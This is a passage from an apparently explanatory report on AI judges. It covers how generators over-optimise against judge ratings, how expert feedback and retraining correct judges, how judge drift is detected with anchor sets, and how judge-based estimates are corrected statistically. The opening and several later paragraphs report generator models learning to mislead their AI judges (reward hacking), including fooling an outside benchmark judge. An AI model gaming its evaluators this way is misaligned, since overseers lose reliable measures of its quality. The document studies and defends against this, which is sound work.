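It also worked on a judge that had played no part in training. Arena-Hard is a widely used benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. On its creative writing prompts, the Llama generator won 89.6% of its comparisons, ahead of the far stronger Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard general prompts. A second version, which learned from a judge that compared answers in pairs, also learned to mislead the judge. It scored 90.8% on the creative writing prompts and 86.2% on the hard ones, close to OpenAI's o3.

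The reasoning judges probably succeeded with the stand-in because they had copied it so well. A judge that learns someone's reasoning can also learn the mistakes in it, and a generator that exploits those mistakes will fool both. When the judges learned from scores alone, the generators found weaknesses that the stand-in didn't share, so its ratings fell and revealed the problem.

A second AI judge therefore can't replace people who read the outputs. Anyone who compared only the AI ratings would have concluded that training was going very well. Reading a hundred outputs was enough to show that it had failed, and readers needed no special expertise to notice that the model wasn't doing the tasks.

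The evidence has limits. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses that another developer's model wouldn't have. The other two generators did much worse on Arena-Hard. Stronger judges now exist, and this strategy might well fail against one of them. But training a generator against that judge would reward any new strategy that worked on it.

Over-optimisation isn't inevitable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a judge that stayed accurate while a small generator trained on its ratings. The tasks had answer keys, so the researchers could check all 25,600 answers from each training run. The judge gave each answer a probability of being correct, and these probabilities differed from the true success rates by about 7 percentage points on average. Its average rating never rose above the generator's real accuracy. Developers who need experts to rate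 outputs lack an answer key, so they can't confirm a judge's accuracy as easily.

### Going back to the experts

If a judge is reliable only for a limited amount of training, developers can pause training when it begins to fail, ask the experts to rate the generator's new outputs, update the judge and resume. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested this remedy on two tasks. In the first, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the expert. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, wrote plans for the first experiment in an AI safety research project, and Claude Opus 4.5 stood in for the expert. In both tasks the judge started from the same model as the generator, so these were self-ratings.

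For each output, the stand-in expert wrote a detailed critique and then gave a score out of 100. Training directly on those scores, with up to roughly 100,000 ratings, raised the expert's average score by 39 points for stories and 18 points for research plans. No human expert could provide that many ratings, so Ye and Benton used these gains as a ceiling and reported how much of the gap each cheaper method closed:

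$$\text{share of the gap recovered} = \frac{\text{method's score} - \text{starting score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{starting score}}$$

A judge given the expert's instructions but no feedback recovered 8% of the gap for stories (about three points) and 39% for research plans (about seven points). Even these gains depended on the expert checking for over-optimisation every 50 to 100 steps, so that training could stop in time.

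The cheapest way to correct the judge was to change its prompt:

1. The generator writes new outputs, and the expert critiques and scores a sample of them.
2. The expert model turns ten of these examples into a rubric. It does this 10 or 20 times, and the three rubrics whose ratings best match the expert's become the new judge.
3. The generator trains on the judge's ratings for 50 steps.
4. The expert rates about 100 new outputs. If the average score has clearly fallen, the process returns to step 1, and otherwise training continues from step 3.

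The alternative was to retrain the judge's weights on the expert's critiques and scores. The judge started with thousands of examples and received a fresh batch on the generator's latest outputs every few hundred steps, whether or not over-optimisation had begun.

| Task | How the judge was updated | Gap recovered | Expert ratings, compared with direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Prompt | Up to 35% | 50 times fewer |
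| Stories | Weights, small batches | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer |
| Stories | Weights, large batches | 100% | 3 times fewer |
| Research plans | Prompt | About 35% | 30 times fewer |
| Research plans | Weights | 100% | 10 times fewer |

Updating the prompt clearly helped with stories, but almost all the gain came by the end of the second round of feedback. For research plans, the updated prompt did no better than the uncorrected judge. Ye and Benton suggest that a more capable model gains less from explicit grading instructions. Putting full examples of the expert's grading in the prompt failed except in one version for stories, which used separate examples for each topic.

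The prompt-based method used most of its expert ratings to choose between rubrics and check for over-optimisation. For stories, writing a rubric took only ten examples, while comparing the rubrics took 800. Choosing the ten examples more selectively didn't improve the judge.

Retraining the weights worked much better but needed more data at the start. With too few examples, retraining made the judge agree with the expert less than before any training. Even the smallest version began with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 in each round. At 15 minutes each, the first 3,000 would take one human expert about 19 working weeks. That is a large but possible job for a team, whereas 100,000 critiques would take one person more than 12 years.

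### Why written feedback lasts longer than scores

For the stories, Ye and Benton also trained a judge on the expert's scores alone. It had as many examples as the large-batch judge above, which supported 800 steps of training between updates, but it led to over-optimisation within 200 steps in every round. Each update brought its ratings sharply back into line with the expert's, but the agreement soon collapsed again.

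A likely reason is that a score, like a pass/fail label, leaves out the reason for the rating. A judge can reproduce the expert's scores by relying on any feature that tends to accompany high ones, such as long descriptive sentences. The generator can then fill its stories with such sentences without improving them. A critique that identifies a weak plot makes that mistake less likely.

The scores seem to have added little. The judge recovered about 80% of the gap when it learned from the critiques alone, the same as when it learned from both critiques and scores. This matters because human experts often find it easier to explain what is wrong with a piece of work than to score it on a 100-point scale.

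However, the comparison changed two things at once. The judge that learned from critiques also wrote a critique before scoring, while the scores-only judge gave a number directly. Some of the benefit may therefore come from reasoning before scoring rather than from learning from critiques. Liu and colleagues separated these two factors better. Their judges that reasoned but had learned only from scores still led to over-optimisation, which suggests that the content of the expert's reasoning matters too. They also found that their other reasoning judges could fail in a less visible way.

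### Predicting whether training will help

Ye and Benton wanted to know in advance whether training on a judge's ratings would raise the expert's ratings as well. Their argument considers one very small training step. Let $A_{\text{judge}}$ be the judge's rating of an output minus its average rating for outputs on the same prompt. A training step makes each output more or less likely in proportion to this number, so the expert's average rating changes by approximately

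$$\Delta J_{\text{expert}} \approx \eta\; \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{expert}} \cdot A_{\text{judge}}\big]$$

where $R_{\text{expert}}$ is the expert's rating and $\eta$ is the size of the step. The result is positive when the two sets of ratings correlate positively within each prompt. The judge doesn't need to match the expert's scores, and it can be far too lenient, as long as it tends to prefer the same outputs.

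If the judge rates four stories on one topic 60, 70, 80 and 90, its average is 75 and the values of $A_{\text{judge}}$ are −15, −5, 5 and 15. Suppose the expert rates the same stories 50, 60, 55 and 75. Multiplying each value of $A_{\text{judge}}$ by the expert's rating and adding the results gives 350, so training should raise the expert's average rating. If the expert gives the last story 40 instead of 75, the total is −175 and training makes the stories worse. The judge and the expert may still agree fairly well about the other three stories, but the judge's favorite has the most influence.

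In practice, the prediction was too optimistic. Ye and Benton applied a more exact version at each step of their training runs, and it nearly always forecast an improvement, even while the expert's ratings were falling. In one case it correctly forecast a drop, but the actual drop was much larger. In later rounds with updated rubrics, the judge's ratings sometimes still correlated positively with the expert's while training made the stories worse.

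One explanation is that quality can fall much faster than it rises. A generator improves its stories gradually, but it can slip into incoherent or endlessly long text within a few steps. The formula assumes that small changes add up smoothly, and it uses a correlation measured on the generator's current outputs. Outputs that the generator almost never writes have little effect on that correlation, even if the judge would give them top marks, but training can make them common. The correlation fell during training, and it fell faster for judges that were easier to exploit.

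The correlation is still useful for choosing between similar judges. The rubrics that correlated better with the expert at the start usually led to better results. But measuring the correlation precisely took around 1,000 expert ratings, and later checks are still needed even when the initial value is good.

All of this evidence comes from two tasks with AI models as the experts, and Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. Results varied considerably between runs that used the same data but a different random starting point, though the differences between methods were larger. The same expert model supplied the feedback and measured the final results, so if a generator had learned to deceive it, as happened to gpt-oss-120b, the measured share of the gap recovered would have gone up.

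### What repeated rounds can fix

Gao and colleagues had predicted that fresh feedback would help, and by how much. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new judge for each round, their formula for reinforcement learning gains an extra term:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, or from four to eight. The prediction assumes that each new judge is as good as the first and that the distances are additive.

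Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with very small models and a seven-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, and most of the benefit came by the third. Some remained after the fourth with every method they tried.

The judge did best when it trained on the ratings from every round. Training on only the latest ratings, or on a fixed-size sample from all rounds, worked less well, partly because the full collection is larger. Combining the judges from earlier rounds was no better than using the newest one, except with larger judges.

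Wolf and colleagues also compared ways of restarting the generator. The safest was to go back to the original model in every round and train it against the improved judge. Generators that continued from the previous round had trouble recovering from over-optimisation because they had lost much of the variety in their outputs, and an updated judge can only reward better answers if the generator still produces some.

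Ye and Benton agree that over-optimisation is hard to undo, so they checked for it often. Yet their generators, which continued from the previous round, recovered most or all of the gap when the judge's weights were retrained. Their judges were far larger and learned from written critiques, so the generators may never have been over-optimised enough to make recovery difficult.

A story generator restarted from the original model recovered the full gap when it trained on the judge from the second or third round, but not when it trained on the first judge. All three judges agreed with the expert about equally well on the original model's stories. The later two did better than the first only on stories from generators that had already trained for several hundred steps, and the first judge had not learned from any of those stories. An expert who reviews only early outputs can't give the judge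 information about these later stories.

Updating the judge can help even before over-optimisation begins. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) points out that a generator's answers become more alike in quality as it improves, so a judge trained on earlier answers is less able to rank them. The paper's method alternates between updating the judge and updating the generator.

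Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) take this furthest in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, updating both the generator and the judge after every 64 comparisons. They also use the judge's uncertainty about each pair to choose which pairs to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their method matched the results of ordinary training on 200,000 comparisons collected in advance. Extrapolating from their results, they expect a 1,000-fold advantage with a million comparisons. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human choices and also graded the results. Human experts would struggle to keep up with a system that needs their answers before each update.

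Baldo and colleagues report the most discouraging result. They listed 20 bad habits that their counselling model had picked up, such as asking several questions at once, and tried to train the judge not to reward them. They added about 15,000 new pairs of replies to the 30,000 or so in the judge's original training data. In each new pair, the preferred reply had none of the habits and the other had at least one. The counselling model then over-optimised against the retrained judge in the same way, mostly with new habits. The judge's accuracy on its test set barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, and did not reveal either problem.

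This isn't a fair test of expert review, because no psychologist rated the new pairs. A program assembled them, using an AI model to spot the habits and the original judge's scores to decide which replies were good. The new judge could therefore inherit any of the original's mistakes that weren't on the list. The judges in Ye and Benton's experiment improved with feedback on whatever the expert noticed in the new outputs, including faults nobody had listed. The two results are compatible if a judge needs fresh assessments of complete outputs as well as corrections of known faults.

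What worked better for Baldo and colleagues was to look for bad habits during training. Every five steps, a large AI model read 32 of the latest replies and could add one habit to a list of penalties, and a smaller model checked each new reply against the list. The reward became

$$r = r_{\text{judge}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of listed habits in the reply})$$

The final benchmark score was 3.80, compared with 3.37 without the penalties. The large model that wrote the penalties also graded the benchmark, which could have favoured this method, but a grader from another developer found a larger difference. The penalties can't catch a habit until it has appeared in several replies. They also depend on an AI model recognising the habit as bad, so a generator that had learned to deceive that model could escape them.

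## How judges drift away from the experts

Judge drift is a loss of agreement over time between a judge and the experts it stands in for. It can happen because the judge changes, the outputs it rates change, or the experts change their minds about what a good output is. It can happen even if nobody trains a generator on the judge's ratings.

Suppose the hospital group's doctors and its judge both used to pass 80% of the generator's answers, and then one week the judge's pass rate falls to 74%. The table lists four possible explanations.

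| What changed | Example | Share the doctors would pass now |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | A silent update makes the judge fail answers that cite no source | 80% |
| The outputs | Patients start asking about a new drug, and the judge fails correct answers about it | 80% |
| The doctors' standard | The doctors stop recommending bed rest for back pain and engineers adjust the generator, but the judge still expects the old advice | 80% |
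| The quality of the answers | A faulty update makes the generator leave out doses | 74% |

The judge's pass rate is 74% in every row, so the engineers can't use it to decide whether to repair the generator or the judge. Drift can also leave the pass rate unchanged. If the doctors become stricter and nobody adjusts the generator, the judge will keep passing 80% of answers while the doctors would pass fewer.

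Engineers can find the cause of the drift by having the judge and the doctors who review its ratings each re-rate old answers, then comparing the new ratings with the earlier ones. This shows whether the judge has changed or the doctors' standard has. To find out whether the judge can handle new kinds of answers, engineers need the doctors to rate some of those too.

The shopping app Taobao uses judges to check the outputs of its recommendation models. *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) lists new shopping habits, new products and revised criteria as reasons a fixed judge becomes unreliable. At each major version update, experts rate recent outputs, and engineers retrain the judge if it performs much worse than they do. For the training data, the engineers favour recent ratings for common verdicts but keep older ones for rare verdicts, because new examples of those are scarce.

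### When the judge itself changes

Many judges run on a model that another company hosts and can replace. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. They had the old and new versions of three open models score the same few hundred machine-learning research proposals, which human reviewers had already assessed.

Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by only about a tenth on average, which could be chance, but it scored the weakest third of proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 did and the strongest third 0.43 higher.

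Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its rationales gave little sign of the problem because it still wrote a specific assessment of each proposal. If the scores had been used to select the top 30% of proposals, the update would have changed 59% of the selection. The same model could still distinguish good work from bad when it reviewed code, so a judge may fail on one task and work on another.

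These problems need different remedies. If all the scores have shifted by a similar amount, engineers can correct them with a formula. If the order has changed, they have to rescore the old outputs with the new judge or keep the old judge. If nearly every output gets the same score, they shouldn't use the new judge for that task. Zhang and Yang propose checking about 200 ratings to tell which problem a new version has. For both Qwen and Gemma, even a formula fitted to the whole pool of proposals explained less than 8% of the variation in individual score changes.

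A new version of a judge can also be better than the old one. Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4 both separated sound proposals from flawed ones more clearly than their predecessors did. Their scores had drifted from the old judges' scores, but this doesn't necessarily mean they had drifted from the experts.

Some changes in a judge's verdicts are only noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models compared the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict on that pair. The answers were deliberately close in quality and their order varied, which would have made reversals more likely. Still, a few changed verdicts after an update are weak evidence of drift.

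### Testing the judge on fixed outputs

An anchor set is a collection of outputs that the judge re-rates regularly. The outputs and their human ratings stay fixed, so a lasting shift in the gap between the human ratings and the judge's must come from the judge rather than from a decline in the generator.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, turns this idea into a continuous test. In the main version, the judge re-rates one of 200 anchors, chosen at random, for every five new outputs. If the judge gives an anchor the rating $y$ and the human rating is $h$, both between 0 and 1, the method records

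$$g = \frac{y - h + 1}{2}$$

This is 0.5 when the two ratings match, and lower when the judge is harsher than the human. Let $q_0$ be the average of $g$ over all the anchors before monitoring starts. To test whether the judge has become harsher, the method keeps a running total that starts at 1. After each re-rating it multiplies the total by

$$1 + \lambda\,(q_0 - g)$$

The total behaves like the account of a gambler who bets that the judge has become harsher, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. The method sets $\lambda$ using only earlier re-ratings. If the judge hasn't changed, the multiplier averages 1, so the total doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100.

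A second total tests whether the judge has become more lenient. Five criteria require ten totals, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts.

Suppose the judge used to match the human ratings on average, so $q_0$ is 0.5, and an update lowers all its ratings by 0.25. The average of $g$ falls to 0.375. With $\lambda = 1.6$, a typical re-rating multiplies the total by 1.2, so the total passes 100 after 26 re-ratings, or about 130 new outputs after the update. When Li simulated a shift of this size with added noise, the median delay was 120 outputs on one dataset and 140 on another.

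Teams commonly run an ordinary significance test after each new rating instead. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows with every test. In Li's simulations, this practice raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the anchor method.

A separate monitor raises an alarm when scores on new outputs fall. If the anchors don't also trigger an alarm, the rule attributes the fall to the generator. If the anchors trigger an alarm before the monitor does, or within a set number of outputs afterwards, the rule attributes the fall to the judge, because a change in the judge makes the monitor's alarm unreliable. The longest window tested was 300 outputs.

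Li tried this on two real changes to a judge that ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The outputs and human ratings came from public datasets of chatbot answers and summaries.

| Change to the judge | Result for chatbot answers | Result for summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced by Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient | Detected in 60 of 60 runs | Detected in 50 of 60 runs |
| Instructed to rate more strictly | Blamed correctly in 110 of 120 runs | Blamed correctly in all 120 runs |

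When the judge became too lenient, the rule never identified the generator as the cause. This was partly guaranteed, because the other monitor looks only for falling scores and a lenient judge raises them. The stricter judge is the better test because it lowers scores. In half of those 120 runs the generator had also become worse, and "judge" still counted as the right answer. A team that gets this verdict therefore has to repair the judge and then check the generator again.

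Too few anchors can lead to a wrong diagnosis, which is worse than slow detection. With 50 anchors and one re-rating for every 20 outputs, the method detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 4 of 60 runs. When Li simulated the larger harsh shift with this smaller set and a window of 50 outputs, the rule wrongly attributed the drop in scores to the generator in 48 of 60 runs, because the falling scores triggered the other monitor long before the anchors supplied enough evidence. With the full set and the same window, this never happened on that dataset.

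### What anchors cannot show

A judge's scores may shift by a different amount on the anchors than on everything else. Gemma 4 was 0.30 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on the anchors that Zhang and Yang used, but only 0.11 stricter on a wider set of proposals. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors and 0.73 stricter on the wider set, so in that case the anchors understated the change.

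Anchors also don't reveal when the judge misrates a new kind of output. In the hospital example, the judge could rate every old answer exactly as before and still reject correct answers about the new drug. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* reports that some judges had trouble with answers from newer models. The judges' weights had not changed, so anchors taken from older models' answers would have shown no drift.

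Retraining on the newer answers improved the judges and reduced their accuracy on the older ones little or not at all. Training an existing judge further on new answers gave a better balance between old and new than training on either kind alone. An anchor set similarly needs new outputs, rated by people, from time to time.

Retraining a generator can also make descriptions of its behaviour out of date. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes training Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own behaviour. An AI model, not an expert, wrote the training labels from the original model's responses. A label might state how the model would begin its answer or explain what it had done in a response.

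After training, the researchers sampled five new responses to each of 120 prompts and checked whether the old labels still fitted, making 3,000 judgements in all. Only 70% of the labels that predicted behaviour still applied, and only 34% of those that explained a response did. Part of the training was meant to keep the model's ordinary behaviour unchanged, but its responses had still become shorter, and some gave only the answer.

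Training probably accounts for only part of the 34%, because each label described a single response and some might not have fitted another response from the original model either. The outdated labels did little visible harm. The model scored 0.907 at detecting its own misbehaviour on the original model's responses and 0.899 on the retrained model's, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A general statement about a model, such as "this model usually leaves out the dose", can become outdated when the model's behavior changes. A judge that has learned to rely on that pattern will then make mistakes. An expert's rating of a particular answer doesn't become outdated in this way, because the answer stays the same.

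Human ratings can still go out of date if the standard behind them changes. A judge that applies the doctors' old advice on back pain will match the old anchors. If engineers retrain it on the new advice, its ratings of those anchors will change, which may set off an alarm even though the judge now agrees better with the doctors. Li therefore recommends refreshing the anchors periodically.

### When raters change their criteria

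Experts' standards can change within a single rating session. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine software practitioners mark a model's outputs as good or bad while a tool built automatic checks to match their verdicts. Most of them worked on a prompt that extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets.

The participants had to rate some outputs to work out the criteria they needed for rating. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. Some added a criterion after seeing an unexpected kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted an existing criterion. For example, two people began by failing any output that included a word that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the words were proper nouns.

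Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Several participants went back to change earlier ratings, but one of them twice failed an output that seemed acceptable in order to stay consistent with previous ratings. Consistent ratings are usually a good sign, but this participant's ratings stayed consistent even though their opinion had changed.

The study was small, and the participants were developers doing an unfamiliar task with a new tool. Doctors who have worked from the same guideline for years might change their criteria less. But any expert can see the generator make mistakes that no guideline covers, and a better understanding of the task is a good reason to change a criterion.

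If the doctors' criteria change while they rate their first 1,000 answers, the judge will learn from a mixture of two standards. Recording which version of the rubric each rating followed would let the engineers find the older ratings and ask the doctors to redo them. Rating a small trial batch before writing the final rubric would also help. One participant suggested that everyone look at 20 examples before choosing any criteria.

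### Updating the judge can make it worse

A team that finds drift can update the judge with recent expert ratings. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, tested repeated updates to a judge's prompt. They use "judge drift" only when the judge stays the same and the outputs or the policy change. Their judges, GPT-5.4-nano and an open Gemma 4 model, scored customer-service conversations from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. They treated the average of three human ratings as the correct score.

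Each judge scored a stream of 500 conversation turns, and the system updated the judge's prompt at six scheduled points. In the rubric method, GPT-5.4, a stronger model, wrote 12 candidate rubrics based on recent human ratings. The system tested them alongside the current rubric and kept the best one. Other methods rewrote the instructions or chose rated examples to put in the prompt.

After 214 turns, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of high-scoring and low-scoring conversations. The next prompt update came about 50 turns later. The table shows how much the updated prompt reduced the judge's average error, compared with the original prompt, in streams that began with low-scoring conversations. A negative figure means the updated prompt increased the error.

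| Judge | What the updates changed | Before the change | Just after it | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | Rubric, small version | 54.3% | −8.4% | 31.8% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | Rubric, medium version | 58.0% | −12.1% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | Instructions, then examples | 50.6% | 20.5% | 27.0% |
| Gemma 4 | Rubric, large version | 59.2% | −11.0% | 38.6% |
| Gemma 4 | Examples | 39.7% | 39.5% | 32.1% |

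The rubrics that improved the judge most before the change made it worse than an untouched judge afterwards. They may have fitted the earlier conversations too closely, although the experiment doesn't prove this. Across all the streams tested, every combination of judge and method was ahead of the original prompt again by the end, but most had not regained their earlier lead. The best method differed between the two judges.

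The timing of updates mattered too. In a smaller test, Kleinkop and colleagues updated the GPT judge's prompt whenever its average error over recent turns became too large. The most sensitive version, which looked at the last 20 turns, cut the overall error of the medium rubric method from 0.53 points under the fixed schedule to 0.47. The least sensitive version raised it slightly, to 0.56.

Those results depend on getting an immediate human rating for every turn. If experts rated only one output in 50, collecting 20 ratings would take 1,000 outputs, and the judge could make many mistakes in that time. A team can limit the damage from a bad update by testing the new prompt on old and new outputs and keeping the previous version.

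### How Netflix monitors its judges

Netflix checks its judges every week with the same three measures it used to tune their rubrics. The sample of about 300 recommendation explanations includes some that passed at once, some that passed after revision and some that the system dropped. It is weighted towards newer titles, where drift is most likely. At least three people rate each explanation, and the majority verdict counts as correct.

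Kong and colleagues at Netflix then compare the judge and each individual rater with the majority verdict. If $M$ is one of the measures, such as fail-recall, the judge must satisfy

$$M(\text{judge}) \ge \text{mean}(M(\text{raters})) - 2 \times \text{sd}(M(\text{raters}))$$

where sd is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the raters' results vary. Suppose three raters have fail-recalls of 0.84, 0.87 and 0.90. Their mean is 0.87 and their standard deviation is 0.03, so the system raises an alert if the judge's fail-recall is below 0.81. Netflix applies the same test separately to newly added titles.

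Three raters are too few to measure the spread reliably. If raters' results follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 0.03 among three of them is compatible with a true value from about 0.016 to 0.19. A judge at 0.83 passes with the original three raters, but would have triggered an alert if their results had been 0.86, 0.87 and 0.88, because the limit would then have been 0.85.

Disagreement between raters also lowers the limit. Kong and colleagues intended this, so that a judge doesn't fail just because the week's sample is hard for people too. But raters may also disagree because a guideline is unclear or one of them is careless. If their results are 0.78, 0.87 and 0.96, the mean is still 0.87 but the limit falls to 0.69. The judge could then miss nearly a third of the bad explanations without triggering an alert.

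Measuring agreement with the majority verdict is also slightly biased against the judge, because each rater helps decide that verdict and the judge doesn't. Suppose three raters and a judge are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes. Each rater will agree with the majority 91% of the time, but the judge only about 88% of the time. Comparing each rater with the other raters' verdicts, as the alternative annotator test does, would avoid this.

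The judges stayed above the limit on every measure throughout the five-week test on Netflix members, including on new titles. That is encouraging, but the limit varies so much that the judges may still have declined moderately. Because they never fell below it, no alert has yet triggered re-tuning in live use. If one does, a person must approve the new rubric before Netflix deploys it, and the old rubric remains available.

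Reviewers also need the human ratings to interpret other warning signs. Kong and colleagues treat a lasting fall in the share of explanations that pass on the first attempt as a sign that the generator has become worse. A stricter judge would produce the same fall, and only a comparison of the judge's ratings with the human ratings can show whether the generator or the judge has changed.

The weekly reviews also found faults that the measures didn't show. Whether some explanations were acceptable depended on how confidently the generator had phrased them. Some compared two stand-up specials that had similar tags but came from very different cultural settings. Others met every required criterion but still read oddly. When such a fault keeps appearing, Netflix's writing experts revise the guidelines for the human raters, and engineers re-tune the judges to match. Some ratings made under the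 old guidelines may then need redoing.

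## How many ratings experts must review, and what error remains

By reviewing a random sample of a judge's ratings, experts can estimate how good a generator is on average, but they will find very few of the individual outputs that the judge rated wrongly. Suppose the hospital group's generator writes 100,000 answers, of which about 76,900 are good. The judge has a pass-recall of 0.95 and a fail-recall of 0.70, so it fails about 3,800 good answers and passes about 6,900 bad ones. If the doctors review 200 ratings at random, they will correct about 22 of the nearly 10,800 mistakes. The same 200 reviews are still enough to estimate the share of good answers to within about five percentage points.

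Engineers can retrain the judge on the 22 corrections, which may also prevent similar mistakes in rating answers that no doctor reads. But the 200 reviews measured the old judge, so the doctors need to review a new random sample to measure the retrained one.

### Correcting the average for known error rates

In practice, the doctors don't know that 76,900 answers are good. They know only that the judge passed 80% of them, which includes bad answers that it should have failed. If $p$ is the true share of good answers and $q$ is the share that the judge passes, then

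$$q = p \times \text{pass-recall} + (1-p)(1 - \text{fail-recall})$$

Solving for $p$ gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{q + \text{fail-recall} - 1}{\text{pass-recall} + \text{fail-recall} - 1} = \frac{0.80 + 0.70 - 1}{0.95 + 0.70 - 1} \approx 0.769$$

The judge's raw figure is three points too high here. With these error rates, the two kinds of mistake cancel out when 85.7% of the answers are good. The raw figure is too high for any generator below that level and too low for any generator above it.

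The denominator is the net detection rate that Meta's team used to audit its judge. When this rate is close to zero, as it was when the team first measured it, a small mistake in the error rates causes a large mistake in the result.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges and works out how uncertain the result is. The uncertainty matters because the doctors have to estimate the error rates from a sample. A random sample of 200 answers will include only about 46 bad ones, and the estimate of fail-recall depends entirely on those. With a sample of that size, the corrected figure has a 95% margin of error of about ±6.2 points.

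If the doctors had counted the good answers among their 200 without using the judge, the margin would have been 5.8 points, so using the judge's 100,000 ratings made the estimate slightly worse. This can happen because the correction uses the doctors' ratings only to measure the judge's error rates, and leaves out how many of the 200 answers were good.

Lee and colleagues show that if pass-recall and fail-recall are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the correction to beat expert ratings alone, even in the best case, where half the outputs are good. If both are 90%, the correction helps when between 17% and 83% of outputs are good. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough for the correction to help. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

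### Adding the gap between the experts and the judge

A second method doesn't use the error rates. The doctors review a random sample, and the engineers subtract the judge's average on that sample from the doctors' average. They then add the difference to the judge's average over all the answers. If the doctors pass 152 of the 200 answers and the judge passed 158, the difference is 76% − 79% = −3 points. Adding this to the judge's overall average of 80% gives an estimate of 77%.

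Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. It gives the right answer on average even if the judge is terrible, because the gap includes all of the judge's bias. A terrible judge does make the gap vary a lot from sample to sample, however. A refined version therefore gives the judge an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat p = \bar y_{\text{expert}} + \lambda\,(\bar q_{\text{all}} - \bar q_{\text{reviewed}})$$

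Here $\bar y_{\text{expert}}$ is the experts' average on the reviewed outputs. The other two terms are the judge's averages on all the outputs and on the reviewed ones. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the basic method, and setting $\lambda = 0$ leaves out the judge's ratings. The best value of $\lambda$ in the example is about 0.72.

The table compares the methods on the example, assuming that the judge rates so many answers that chance hardly affects its own average.

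| Method, with 200 random expert ratings | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Error-rate correction | ±6.2 points |
| Expert ratings alone | ±5.8 points |
| Judge's average plus the gap | ±4.5 points |
| The same, with the best weight on the judge | ±4.3 points |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for large random samples the gap method is always more precise than the error-rate correction. They also show that for large samples of pass/fail ratings, no method that uses the same data and makes no further assumptions can be more precise than the weighted version of the gap method.

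### Why old reviews may not fit new outputs

An advantage of the error-rate correction is that it can work with old reviews. Suppose a faulty update reduces the share of good answers from 77% to 50%, while the judge's error rates stay the same. The judge now passes 62.5% of the answers. Adding last month's gap of −3 points gives 59.5%, which is 9.5 points too high, but the error-rate correction gives (0.625 − 0.3) / 0.65 = 50%. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, it was the only one of five methods to remain unbiased after this kind of shift.

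The error rates may not stay the same, though. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when engineers measure a judge's error rates on one generator and use them for another. Two judges assessed the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions, and an answer key took the place of experts. The correction used error rates measured on Qwen's answers only. These are the results for biology:

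| Estimate of Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5 | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 points | +4.8 points |
| Raw judge ratings | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Error-rate correction with Qwen's error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Weighted gap method, with separate reviews for each generator | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The correction made the comparison much less accurate than the raw ratings did, and the true value fell well outside its margins of error. Mistral Large had passed 98.8% of Qwen's good answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. The correction used Qwen's figure for both, so it counted many of Gemma 3's good answers as bad. The Gemma judge was just as harsh on good answers from its own model family, so belonging to the same family doesn't guarantee lenient ratings.

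The gap method chose the right winner but exaggerated its lead. Fiedler randomly split the questions into reviewed and unreviewed sets only once, so the exaggeration may have come from an unlucky split. The net detection rate for Gemma 3 was also very low, at 0.09 and 0.18, so no one should have trusted a close comparison.

In the full loop, the generator changes every time it trains on the judge's ratings. Engineers who reuse error rates from an earlier version make the same assumption that failed here. It is safer for experts to review a new random sample from each version and for engineers to use the gap method.

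### How many reviews it takes

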